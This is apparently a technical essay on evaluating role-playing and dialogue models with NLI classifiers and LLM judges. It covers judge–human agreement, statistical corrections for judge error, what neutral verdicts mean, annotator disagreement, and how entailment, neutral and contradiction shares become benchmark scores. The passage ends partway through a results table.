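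Peng and colleagues first used GPT-4.1-mini to test the rules. They then trained a DeBERTa model with 0.1 billion parameters on a 1% sample of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and rebuilt the trees. On the Fandom benchmark, the final role-playing score was 61.01 with DeBERTa as the judge and 60.82 with GPT-4.1-mini. On *BanG Dream!*, the scores were 79.04 and 77.71, respectively.

These figures are a strong practical reason to use the small judge, but they do not show that it gives the same verdicts. The final score measures the actions a role-playing model produces with the help of the finished tree. Two judges could disagree about many individual actions and still keep mostly the same rules, or keep different rules that help the model equally.

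The small classifier also replaced Llama 3.1 8B in deciding which branches of a tree fit the current scene during role-play. It may have been worse at testing rules but better at choosing branches, and the final score doesn't show the two effects separately.

Peng and Shang measured agreement directly in the earlier study, though on a different task. They trained a small DeBERTa model to answer questions about a scene, such as whether someone is insulting the character, using 90% of 20,759 answers from GPT-4.1. It matched GPT-4.1 on only 70.53% of the rest. Even so, a one-billion-parameter Llama model role-played better when DeBERTa answered these questions than when it answered them itself. Its score rose from 58.43 to 60.21 for main characters and from 62.59 to 64.25 for minor ones, so DeBERTa's answers were apparently better than Llama's own.

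The 70.53% measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. GPT-4.1 may be wrong in some cases where the two models disagree, and both may be wrong in some cases where they agree. An experimenter who wants to use a distilled judge should compare it directly with human labels, preferably on the same cases used to check the large model.

### Two human checks of the role-playing judge

In both role-playing studies, humans checked the verdicts on generated actions. Peng and Shang examined five cases for each of their 83 characters, 415 in all. Peng and colleagues examined 200 cases for each verdict.

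| Verdict | Agreement in the 2025 study | Agreement in the 2026 study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entailed | 92.35% | 90.5% |
| Neutral | 90.91% | 92.0% |
| Contradicted | 88.89% | 88.5% |

Agreement of about 90% is encouraging for a task that depends on the vague idea of "character logic". In both studies the lowest figure is for contradictions, but the samples are too small to make much of that. For a share *p* measured on *n* random cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

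$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 cases and 90.5% agreement, the margin of error is 4.1 percentage points either way. For the other two verdicts, it is 3.8 and 4.4 points. The 3.5-point gap between neutral and contradicted could easily be due to chance. The 2025 margins can't be calculated because Peng and Shang do not say how many of the 415 cases had each verdict. If only 45 were contradictions, the margin for that verdict would be about nine points.

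#### Why these figures do not give recall

The percentages are precisions. In the 2026 check, people reviewed 200 actions that the judge had labelled contradicted and agreed with the judge on 177. Calculating recall would also require the number of actions that the judge labelled neutral or entailed but people would label contradicted. That number depends on how common each verdict is in the full data, which a sample with 200 of each does not reflect.

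In the table of 2,000 pairs, the judge classifies 20% of pairs as contradicted, and its recall for contradictions is 89.8%. Suppose it instead classified 5% as contradicted, 50% as neutral and 45% as entailed, with the same precisions and the same kinds of mistakes. Correct "contradicted" verdicts would make up 4.4% of all pairs, while contradictions misclassified as neutral would still make up 2%, so recall would fall to 69%. A judge could therefore miss nearly a third of the contradictions without any change in the published agreement rates.

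#### What the checks cover

The 2026 check covers the prompt that compares a generated action with the reference action, since that prompt produces the labels "entailed", "neutral" and "contradicted". Peng and colleagues also checked the prompt that marks intent, emotion and other features as matched or not matched, and found agreement of 89.0% and 90.5% on its two labels. They report no human check of the prompt that tests rules, which answers yes, no or unknown and produces the tens of thousands of verdicts behind each tree.

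Indirect evidence suggests that the rule verdicts are useful. When Peng and colleagues put the rejected rules back into the trees, the average score fell from 61.01 to 59.52 on Fandom and from 79.04 to 77.36 on *BanG Dream!*, so the rules the judge removed did more harm than good overall. This doesn't show how often the judge was right about a single action. Checking 200 cases for each answer would have taken little work compared with the 40,620 calls.

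The checks also don't show whether different people apply "character logic" the same way. Neither study reports how often two people agreed, or whether they saw the judge's verdict before deciding. Someone who sees "neutral" first may accept it as reasonable even if they would have chosen "entailed" on their own. Balamurali and Cheng had three people label every answer and published the agreement between each pair, which was usually above 95%. But their question, whether an answer matched a reference, was much clearer.

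A judge that agrees well with people on single verdicts may still rank methods differently than they would. Peng and Shang compared giving a model a character's whole profile with giving it only the parts relevant to the scene. The selective method scored slightly higher by NLI verdicts (for minor characters, 66.73 against 65.70), but lost this advantage when people chose between the two methods' responses. Peng and Shang suggest that the selective method left out useful details. NLI has only three labels, so two responses of different quality can receive the same verdict.

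### Correcting a reported share

If a judge's error rate is known, an experimenter can estimate how people would have labelled the same actions. Suppose a judge calls 30% of a model's actions entailed, 50% neutral and 20% contradicted, and the 2026 agreement rates apply. Then 9.5% of the "entailed" verdicts are wrong, as are 8% of the "neutral" ones and 11.5% of the "contradicted" ones.

The published rates don't reveal which label people preferred in those cases, so the correction needs an assumption. One possibility is that judges mostly confuse neighbouring labels. The wrong "entailed" and "contradicted" verdicts would then really be neutral, and the wrong "neutral" ones might split evenly between the other two labels. The corrected shares are:

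- Entailed: 0.30 × 0.905 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 29.15%
- Neutral: 0.50 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.095 + 0.20 × 0.115 = 51.15%
- Contradicted: 0.20 × 0.885 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 19.7%

These shares barely differ from the raw ones because the mistakes nearly cancel out. Other assumptions give different results.

| Assumption about the wrong verdicts | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 30.00% | 50.00% | 20.00% |
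| Neighbouring labels, wrong "neutral" split evenly | 29.15% | 51.15% | 19.70% |
| Neighbouring labels, wrong "neutral" all entailed | 31.15% | 51.15% | 17.70% |
| Neighbouring labels, wrong "neutral" all contradicted | 27.15% | 51.15% | 21.70% |
| "Entailed" and "contradicted" confused with each other, wrong "neutral" split evenly | 31.45% | 46.00% | 22.55% |

The studies score entailed as 100, neutral as 50 and contradicted as 0. On that scale, the average would be 56.7 in the third row and 52.7 in the fourth. This four-point difference is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the rule trees and human-written profiles on the Fandom benchmark. That comparison would still be sound if the judge made the same mistakes on both methods, but neither study reports the judge's agreement with human labels separately for each method.

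The agreement rates are estimated from 200 cases per verdict. Under the first assumption, their margins of error leave the entailed share uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, which is more than the correction of 0.85 points. The correction is still worth doing because it shows how much the result depends on the judge. Publishing all nine counts from the human check, instead of three percentages, would remove the need to assume anything about the wrong verdicts.

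#### Starting from recall

The judge's precision can change when the mix of outputs changes. If a new model produces far more entailed actions, a larger share of the judge's "entailed" verdicts will probably be right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore start from recall in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

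Let θ be the true share of right answers, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some right answers and, by mistake, some wrong ones, so the share it accepts is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

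The NLI classifier in Balamurali and Cheng's study accepted 81.0% of right answers and rejected 90.5% of wrong ones. It accepted 61.6% of all the answers, which is 11 points below the true share of right answers. The formula gives (0.616 + 0.905 − 1) / (0.905 + 0.810 − 1), or 73%, which matches the true share because the error rates were measured on the same answers. Error rates normally come from a smaller labelled set and are less exact.

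Raw verdicts also make differences look smaller. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model improves from 50% right to 90%, the share of answers the judge accepts rises from 60% to 84%, so a gain of 40 points looks like 24. The true gap is multiplied by the denominator of the formula, which is 0.6 here.

The method also works with three labels. Each raw share is then a sum over the true labels, and the experimenter solves three equations instead of one. Solving them requires recall figures, which the role-playing checks do not provide. Having people label a random sample of cases, without regard to the verdict, would provide these figures.

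#### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction that does not need separate error rates. The experimenter has people label a random sample of cases, then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the raw share. If the judge accepts 62% of the sample and people accept 73%, its average error is −11 points. If it accepts 58% of a much larger set, the corrected share is 58 + 11, or 69%. With three labels, the experimenter can correct the share of each label in the same way.

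*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains a proof that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, provided that the labelled cases are like the rest. It can also be more precise. Suppose that people label 200 random answers from Balamurali and Cheng's collection and the NLI classifier judges an unlimited number of similar ones. According to the published variance formulas, the 95% margins would be about:

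- 7.1 points either way with the Rogan–Gladen formula
- 6.2 points using only the 200 human labels, with no judge at all
- 5.4 points when subtracting the average error

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. However, Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the labelled set has a different proportion of right answers from the set under study, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Subtracting the average error can give a biased estimate in that situation, so the Rogan–Gladen formula is safer with older labels from a different mix. Subtraction is the better choice when the labels come from a fresh random sample of the set under study.

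*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test for decisions such as whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test first estimates the judge's error rates from labelled cases, then allows for them when testing the judge's verdicts on a large unlabelled set.

#### When the judge treats two models differently

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates for several models saves labelling but can reverse a comparison between them. The study measures a judge by Youden's *J*, which is *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The NLI classifier in the question-answering study has a *J* of about 0.72.

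Fiedler had two language models judge answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, had a *J* of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.67 and 0.64. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better one lower with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large enough difference in *J*, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

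Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model, with its margin of error, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the two models' values clearly differ, each model needs its own correction. If they don't clearly differ, a small difference may still exist, which matters when the models are nearly tied.

For the role-playing studies, people would label a random sample of actions from each method without knowing the method or the judge's verdict. A rule tree might lead a model to write short, definite actions, while a long profile might lead to vaguer ones. If the judge accepted one style more readily, an overall agreement rate of 90% would not reveal it.

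## What a neutral verdict can mean

Because neutral is a catch-all label, at least six situations can lead to it:

- The texts are about different things. The premise is that Haruhi recruits people to play minions, and the hypothesis is that Kyon's sister is learning to swim.
- The hypothesis adds a plausible detail. The prediction is that Haruhi recruits the minions during the lunch break, but the premise doesn't mention a time.
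- The hypothesis is more specific than the premise. The premise is that Haruhi buys a costume, and the hypothesis is that she buys a cape.
- The evidence is partial. Haruhi has been asking classmates whether they own black cloaks, which makes it more likely that she is casting minions but doesn't establish it.
- Readers disagree. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a speaker who complains that a venue is too small because about 40,000 people had to squeeze in. Does it follow that the venue "doesn't hold many people"? Three of five annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and nobody chose neutral.
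- The judge is unsure. A classifier might give a pair that people find easy probabilities of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32, so that neutral wins by a hair.

Someone scoring a role-playing model has to respond to a neutral verdict differently depending on its cause. If the prediction is unrelated, the model has failed. If the prediction adds a plausible detail, it may be a good guess. If the judge is unsure, the fault is in the measurement.

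People don't always choose neutral when a hypothesis adds information to the premise. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, the premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". Although the premise mentions no report, 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Only 7 did so when a hypothesis added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers overlook an addition when it is peripheral to the point of the sentence. Readers can also accept a hypothesis that is more specific than the premise. For example, 82 of 100 agreed that if technological advances come in waves, then advances in electronics do too.

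### How common neutral verdicts are

About a third of the pairs in the Stanford corpus are neutral, but the share can be far higher in text that wasn't written for NLI.

In *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, Mersinias and Mahowald (2023) ran a trained classifier on text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the prompt as the premise and GPT-3's continuation as the hypothesis. At low randomness, where GPT-3 chose only among its likeliest next words, 83.62% of the verdicts were neutral, 12.93% were entailment and 3.44% were contradiction. At high randomness, 86.20% were neutral, 1.37% were entailment and 12.41% were contradiction.

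Good text should mostly be neutral, so these figures are not a sign of bad writing. A continuation that followed from the prompt would add nothing, and one that contradicted it would be incoherent. Human annotators had marked the errors in these passages, and the classifier labelled 95.0% of the error-free text neutral at low randomness and 91.6% at high randomness. At low randomness, it labelled 28.9% of the repetitive text entailed, more than twice the overall rate. But neutral was still the most common label for every type of error, so the label alone is weak evidence of quality.

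Mersinias and Mahowald also used the classifier to filter the output of another model, GPT-J. They kept a sentence only if the classifier gave a probability above 0.85 that it was neutral with respect to each earlier sentence. On a five-point scale, annotators rated the filtered text about 0.5 points higher than ordinary output at low randomness and 0.7 points higher at high randomness. In a summary, by contrast, a neutral sentence is a fault because the source doesn't support it.

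People, like classifiers, often give neutral verdicts. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), people compared 1,143 claims with sentences that might support or contradict them, and labelled 905 of the pairs (79%) neutral.

### Whether hedging explains the neutral health answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) asked each of four language models 100 questions about disease outbreaks in Bangladesh. A classifier of the same type as in the GPT-3 study compared each answer with the passage the question was based on, which came from a World Health Organization report or a journal article. Of the 400 verdicts, 61.5% were neutral, 32.8% were contradiction and 5.8% were entailment.

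Hasan attributes the neutral verdicts to hedging, meaning that the models gave cautious answers that the passages neither supported nor contradicted. The study did not measure hedging, but its results for each model allow a rough test of this explanation. Each neutral share below is 100% minus the shares of the other two verdicts.

| Model | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
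| GPT-4 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 74% | 25% |

Hasan describes GPT-4's answers as assertive and decisive. If hedging produced the neutral verdicts, GPT-4 should have had few of them, but its share is almost exactly the average. Gemini Pro had by far the fewest, and Hasan gives no evidence that it hedged less than the others. Four models are too few to show whether hedging explains the neutral verdicts, but that explanation fits poorly with Hasan's account of their behaviour.

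Hedging is also a doubtful cause of neutral verdicts in principle, because a hedged claim is weaker and so easier to entail. A passage reporting that dengue killed 1,700 people in a year supports "dengue may have killed over a thousand people" at least as well as it supports "dengue killed over a thousand people". Hedging could change a verdict from contradiction to neutral, but it should rarely change one from entailment to neutral.

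Two other causes seem at least as likely. The premises were whole passages, which Laban and colleagues had found hard for NLI classifiers. The models may also have given correct facts that the passages left out. Three checks would help to separate the explanations:

- Copy one sentence from each passage and submit it as the hypothesis. If many of these verdicts are neutral, the classifier cannot handle the passages.
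- Delete the hedging words from the neutral answers and judge them again. If hedging was the cause, many verdicts should change.
- Have people mark any facts in the neutral answers that the passages don't mention.

The study's second automatic judge can't be used to check these verdicts, because a data file was missing from the reported run and Hasan used synthetic scores in place of the judge's real ones.

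### How often people disagree

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement comes only from careless labelling. Fifty people rated each of 500 pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

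If people agreed on an answer apart from random error, their ratings should form a single cluster around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then tested both on held-back ratings. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. The second cluster generally helped predict the held-back ratings, so it reflected a real difference of opinion.

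An average can hide disagreement between raters. If half of them put the slider at one end and half at the other, the mean is in the middle and looks neutral, although nobody gave that answer. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* therefore distinguishes "true" neutral, where a reader finds no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction, from "conflicting" neutral, where there are strong reasons for both.

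Raters disagreed more when they had more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a pair of words, then the sentences containing them, then a full paragraph as the premise, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of this increase, but fatigue should spread the ratings out at random, and the evidence for separate clusters also grew between words and sentences before levelling off. Context gives readers more to interpret, and they may interpret it differently.

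The largest collection of such labels is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. It has 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples, of which 3,113 come from the Stanford corpus and MultiNLI, a later dataset of text including fiction, letters and telephone calls. Nie and colleagues chose those 3,113 because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label, so they show how people disagree on difficult pairs but can't be used to estimate how often people disagree in general.

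Jiang and de Marneffe found 604 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI where no label received 60 or more of the 100 annotator votes. If we count only labels with at least 20 votes, neutral was one of the contested labels in 572 of these pairs. In the other 32, annotators were split between entailment and contradiction.

Jiang and de Marneffe also read 450 pairs closely to find out why people might disagree. The most common reason was that an inference was likely but not certain. In one story, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. When annotators judged whether Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. They may all have thought it likely and differed only over how likely an inference must be to count as entailment.

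In other pairs, the text has more than one reading. In one premise, Jahangir's wife built a monument for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister", and the hypothesis is that Jahangir held that post. The votes were 24 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction. Readers who assume there was only one prime minister see a contradiction, while those who allow for two at different times see a neutral pair. Each reader may have been quite certain, so the 24 votes for entailment don't imply a 24% chance that the hypothesis is true.

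#### Strict and common-sense readings

Two people who understand a text the same way may still demand different amounts of proof. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* discusses the premise that a woman is cutting a tomato and the hypothesis that she is slicing it. The pair is neutral by a strict standard, since she could be cutting the tomato into squares, but by a looser standard the premise entails the hypothesis.

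Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that annotators without careful instructions struggle to draw the line between strict deduction and fallible common sense. They studied arguments that draw a conclusion from two or three premises. In one, the premises are that the Grand Canyon has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape and that the canyon is a landscape. The conclusion is that erosion best explains the canyon's width. The premises don't connect erosion to the widening, but a casual reader might still accept the conclusion.

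To fix this, they replaced the single question with several. Annotators scored each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and redundancy, and in some cases for factual accuracy, then scored whether the premises were sufficient. The canyon argument got 2 for sufficiency. Annotators agreed on 79% of arguments, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets whose annotators answered only a general question about the reasoning. The separate questions may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the annotators were four of the researchers, working from a list of more than 30 conditions.

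### Whether models predict the disagreement

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities from BERT, a leading model at the time, did not reflect how people divided over the labels. A probability of 0.6 for entailment, for example, did not mean that 60% of readers would choose it. Even on pairs where BERT chose the majority label, its probabilities were much further from the shares of people who chose each label than chance would explain. It sometimes put nearly all the probability on one label when people disagreed, or spread it over several labels when they agreed.

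Later models do somewhat better. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and compared each model's probabilities with the human shares in ChaosNLI before and after the reasoning. In nearly every case, reasoning brought them closer, even when it made the model worse at picking the majority label. For example, one Qwen model's accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its distance from the human shares fell from 0.093 to 0.080 (0 would be a perfect match).

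Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On the MultiNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human shares. The model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in that distance. The reasoning therefore determines which label gets the highest probability, but how the remaining probability is divided depends mostly on the model.

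Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a less favourable result for models trained to reason on problems with one right answer. On texts that strongly divided people, these models predicted the human shares better than ordinary models of the same size in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step helped in 70%. The two studies are compatible, since writing out reasoning can help even if training on single-answer problems hurts. However, Ni and colleagues tested hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, so their result may not carry over to NLI.

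They also compared two ways to get a prediction from a prompted model. Asking what percentage of annotators would choose a label was better in over 90% of comparisons than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. An experimenter whose judge returns only labels can ask it for percentages instead with little extra effort.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models also tend to disagree with people, and with one another, about the texts that divide people. Running several judges can therefore help find contested cases, even if none predicts the exact split. According to the summary of recent work in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), models partly match the split among people, and how closely they match it varies by model.

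### Ways to split the label

The simplest change is to have the judge first decide whether the premise is relevant to the hypothesis, and only then whether it supports or contradicts it. A prediction about swimming lessons would be judged irrelevant, while the black cloaks would count as relevant but insufficient evidence.

Another option is a "not enough information" answer, which is useful only if its definition separates missing information from irrelevance. Peng and colleagues' "unknown" answer covers both. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* separates them by calling a pair neutral if the texts themselves show that the evidence is irrelevant, and "ambiguous" if the label depends on whether both texts refer to the same thing. Annotators found that 135 of the 1,143 pairs were ambiguous. Three of them labelled 102 claims separately and agreed closely, with a kappa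 of 0.83.

Jiang and de Marneffe trained a classifier to give a fourth label, "Complicated", to pairs with any kind of annotator disagreement. It recognised these pairs less well than pairs with any of the three ordinary labels. Such pairs have little in common, and the label does not show which answers are in dispute. They had more success with a classifier that could give a pair several labels. The Sir James pair would then be "entailed or neutral", and the pair about 40,000 people "entailed or contradicted".

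For behaviour, a scale can also record how clearly a trait appears. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with detailed profiles who ask an AI agent to do a web task. A judge read the user's messages and rated 11 aspects of the profile as clearly expressed, weakly expressed, not expressed or contradicted. If a profile describes someone who wants every detail, a request for a brief answer contradicts that trait, while a message that doesn't mention length leaves it unexpressed.

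The distinction matters because most traits have no reason to come up in a given conversation. On average, the users clearly expressed only 15.4% of their traits. The judge rated the user's accessibility needs as not expressed 95% of the time, but this isn't evidence that the model played the user badly. The conversations worth inspecting are the 11.1% that contained at least one contradiction.

Finer grades are harder to apply consistently. Two people checked the judge's ratings on 8,712 items. They agreed with the judge on 90.7% and 88.1% of items when the only question was whether an aspect was clearly expressed, but on 72.8% and 64.9% when "clearly", "weakly" and "not expressed" were separate answers. Li and colleagues also had them count contradictions as "not expressed", so this check does not show how well the judge distinguishes contradicted aspects from those that are simply not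 expressed.

### Sorting neutral verdicts by cause

An experimenter who already has a large set of three-label verdicts can find out what the neutral ones contain by sorting a sample by hand:

1. Draw about 200 neutral verdicts at random for each model or method under comparison. Mix in some entailed and contradicted ones, so that the people who sort them can't guess the verdict.
2. Run the judge again on each pair with a reworded prompt, or look at the probabilities if it is a classifier. Note where the label changes or the probabilities are close.
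3. Have at least three people mark every label that a reasonable reader could choose, with a brief reason. If they all mark only "entailed" or only "contradicted", the judge made a mistake, and the notes from step 2 show whether it was unsure or confidently wrong.
4. If people mark different labels, or several, file the pair under disagreement. Their reasons will show whether the cause is an ambiguous text or a different standard of proof, which clearer instructions might fix.
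5. For the pairs that everyone marks as neutral only, check whether both texts concern the same person, event or trait. If they don't, file the pair under different subjects.
6. Delete anything in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't mention, such as "during the lunch break". If the premise entails what is left, the cause is an added detail.
7. Replace narrow terms with broader ones, such as "cape" with "costume". If the premise now entails the hypothesis, the cause is specificity.
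8. Ask whether the premise makes the hypothesis more or less believable. If it does, the evidence is partial. If not, the texts share a subject but have no bearing on each other.

The notes from step 2 should stay separate from the other causes, because a judge's confidence is often low on the same pairs that people disagree about. If 40 of 200 pairs are about different subjects, the share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The true number of unrelated outputs may be higher, since some judges label unrelated texts as contradictions.

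The counts then show what to change. If many predictions only add a detail, splitting them into single claims will let the judge credit the part that the premise supports. If many are about a different subject from the premise, the role-playing model may be missing the point of the scene, or the guiding question may be too vague. The judge's mistakes matter most when testing rules. Rule accuracy leaves out neutral verdicts, so a bad rule will score too high if the judge labels its counterexamples neutral.

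## Turning verdicts into a score

A benchmark usually reduces thousands of verdicts to one number. The formulas differ mainly in how much credit they give a neutral verdict, and that choice can decide which system scores higher.

Let *E*, *N* and *C* be the shares of entailed, neutral and contradicted verdicts, which add up to 1. (For a single pair of texts, they can be the classifier's three probabilities instead.) Many of the common scores then have the form

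$$\text{score} = E + \lambda N$$

where λ is the credit for a neutral verdict. An entailed verdict earns 1 and a contradicted one earns nothing. With λ = 0 the score is the entailed share, and with λ = 1 it is the share of outputs that contradict nothing.

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, set λ to 0.30 for short answers to exam questions. They compare a model's answer with a reference answer in both directions, weighting the direction with the reference as the premise 0.85 and the other 0.15. To choose these numbers, they tried many combinations on 1,000 labelled answers and kept the one that best reproduced a ranking of eight kinds of answer, from exact to contradictory. In a test on 7,827 other answers, the score ranked the better of two answers of different kinds higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the best older metric and 50% for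 guessing.

The value 0.30 fits those answers and that ranking, so it may not suit another task. No value of λ can separate two neutral answers of different quality. Suppose a question asks for three European cities. One answer adds a correct remark about where they are, and another adds a city in Asia. If the reference answer mentions neither addition, both answers may be labelled neutral. Yotkova and colleagues' score had an AUC of 94.4% when separating incomplete answers from wrong ones, but only 69.5% when separating correct answers with true additions from correct answers with false ones.

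### Entailment alone, and entailment minus contradiction

Many judges of summaries, including the sentence-by-sentence method in *SummaC*, use the probability of entailment alone, so a neutral text scores as badly as a contradicted one. This is reasonable for a summary, where an unsupported claim is a fault even if the source doesn't contradict it, but it can be too harsh on dialogue. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, give the example of a chatbot whose source compares American pancakes to Scotch pancakes. The chatbot replies that it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch ones. The dataset labels this reply faithful, although the source does not support its claim to love them.

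Steen and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, because a high probability of contradiction is a more reliable sign of an unfaithful text than a low probability of entailment. On the datasets in *TRUE*, their classifier gave about 2,700 faithful texts a probability of entailment near zero. It labelled almost all of these neutral, whereas nearly all the texts it labelled as contradictions were unfaithful. Suppose two replies each have a 0.05 probability of entailment, so that entailment alone would give them the same score. If the first has 0.90 on neutral and 0.05 on contradiction, its score after subtraction is 0. If the second has 0.05 on neutral and 0.90 on contradiction, its score is −0.85.

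The subtraction raised the average AUC on nine datasets by 1.9 points. Nearly all of that came from two dialogue datasets, which gained 9.1 and 6.5 points. The other seven gained an average of 0.2 points, and scores on two of them fell by less than the margin of error. The method is therefore most useful where faithful texts often contain harmless additions. Steen and colleagues also trained the classifier on examples padded with chatty phrases, and averaged 15 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. With all three changes, a model with 350 million parameters reached an average AUC of 83.2%, compared with 81.5% for the 11-billion-parameter model that had led the original comparison.

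Entailment minus contradiction runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 shows how much credit it gives to neutral:

$$\frac{E - C + 1}{2} = \frac{E - C + (E + N + C)}{2} = E + \frac{N}{2}$$

So this score gives neutral half credit, or λ = 0.5. It also gives zero both to a pair with all its probability on neutral and to one with 0.45 on entailment, 0.10 on neutral and 0.45 on contradiction. The second split may mean that readers would disagree about whether the pair is an entailment or a contradiction.

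*MENLI* (2022) tries 15 ways to combine the three probabilities and the two directions. One is entailment minus neutral, which gives a purely neutral text −1 and a purely contradicted one 0. That would be a strange choice for judging a character's behaviour, because contradicting the description would score higher than being neutral to it. Kabongo and Guigue use entailment minus contradiction for their product explanations, so a negative score means the contradictions outweigh the entailments.

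### Adding up labels

When a judge returns only labels, an experimenter can count an entailed verdict as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1. Researchers on dialogue add these values over all the sentences in a chatbot's persona and call the total the C score. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the persona sentences and *r* is the reply, it is

$$\text{C score} = \sum_i \text{NLI}(p_i, r)$$

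Dividing the total by the number of sentences gives *E* − *C*. Without this division, a persona with ten sentences can score twice as high as one with five.

*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses this score with a classifier that is 84.1% accurate on one set of conversations and 82.3% on another. The classifier therefore misjudges about one pair in six, which is a serious problem if most verdicts are neutral, because the true total is then close to zero and a few mistakes can change it a lot.

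*Improving Contextual Coherence in Variational Personalized and Empathetic Dialogue Agents* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2022) reports totals of this size. It compares each reply with the earlier utterances in the conversation, using the same three values. On one dataset, the averages for eight systems ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0906. The highest average means that entailments outnumbered contradictions by about nine per hundred replies. The paper describes this as a 121% improvement over a similar system without its main addition, but the difference is only about five per hundred replies. Percentages are a poor way to compare scores that can be zero or negative. The improvement may still be real, since human evaluators found the new system's replies more coherent in 44% of comparisons and less coherent in 11%.

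A total near zero can mean that almost every verdict was neutral or that the entailments and contradictions cancelled out. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by also reporting contradictions separately. In conversations between two users with negative personas, both the C score and the contradiction figure tended to be higher. A reader who saw only the C score would have concluded that these conversations were more consistent.

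Human ratings also have trouble distinguishing systems when most pairs are neutral. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019), people labelled most of the sampled replies neutral, and the remaining differences between systems were too small to be statistically significant.

### The 100, 50 and 0 scale

Both role-playing studies give 100 points for an entailed action, 50 for a neutral one and 0 for a contradicted one, then average the points. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) uses the same scale on the 2025 benchmark. Since *N* = 1 − *E* − *C*, the average is

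$$S = 100E + 50N = 100E + 50(1 - E - C) = 50 + 50(E - C)$$

The score therefore depends only on the share of entailed actions minus the share of contradicted ones. A system whose actions are all neutral scores 50, so 50 is a more useful baseline than 0.

The table applies this to Peng and colleagues' results. The gap is the entailed share minus the contradicted share, in percentage points. The human-written profile's *BanG Dream!* score is an average of the published scores for the eight bands.

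| Method | Fandom score | Gap | *BanG Dream!* score | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always neutral | 50.00 | 0.0 | 50.00 | 0.0 |
| Training the model on the character's past actions | 45.68 | −8.6 | 62.86 | 25.7 |
| No profile | 55.57 | 11.1 | 65.50 | 31.0 |
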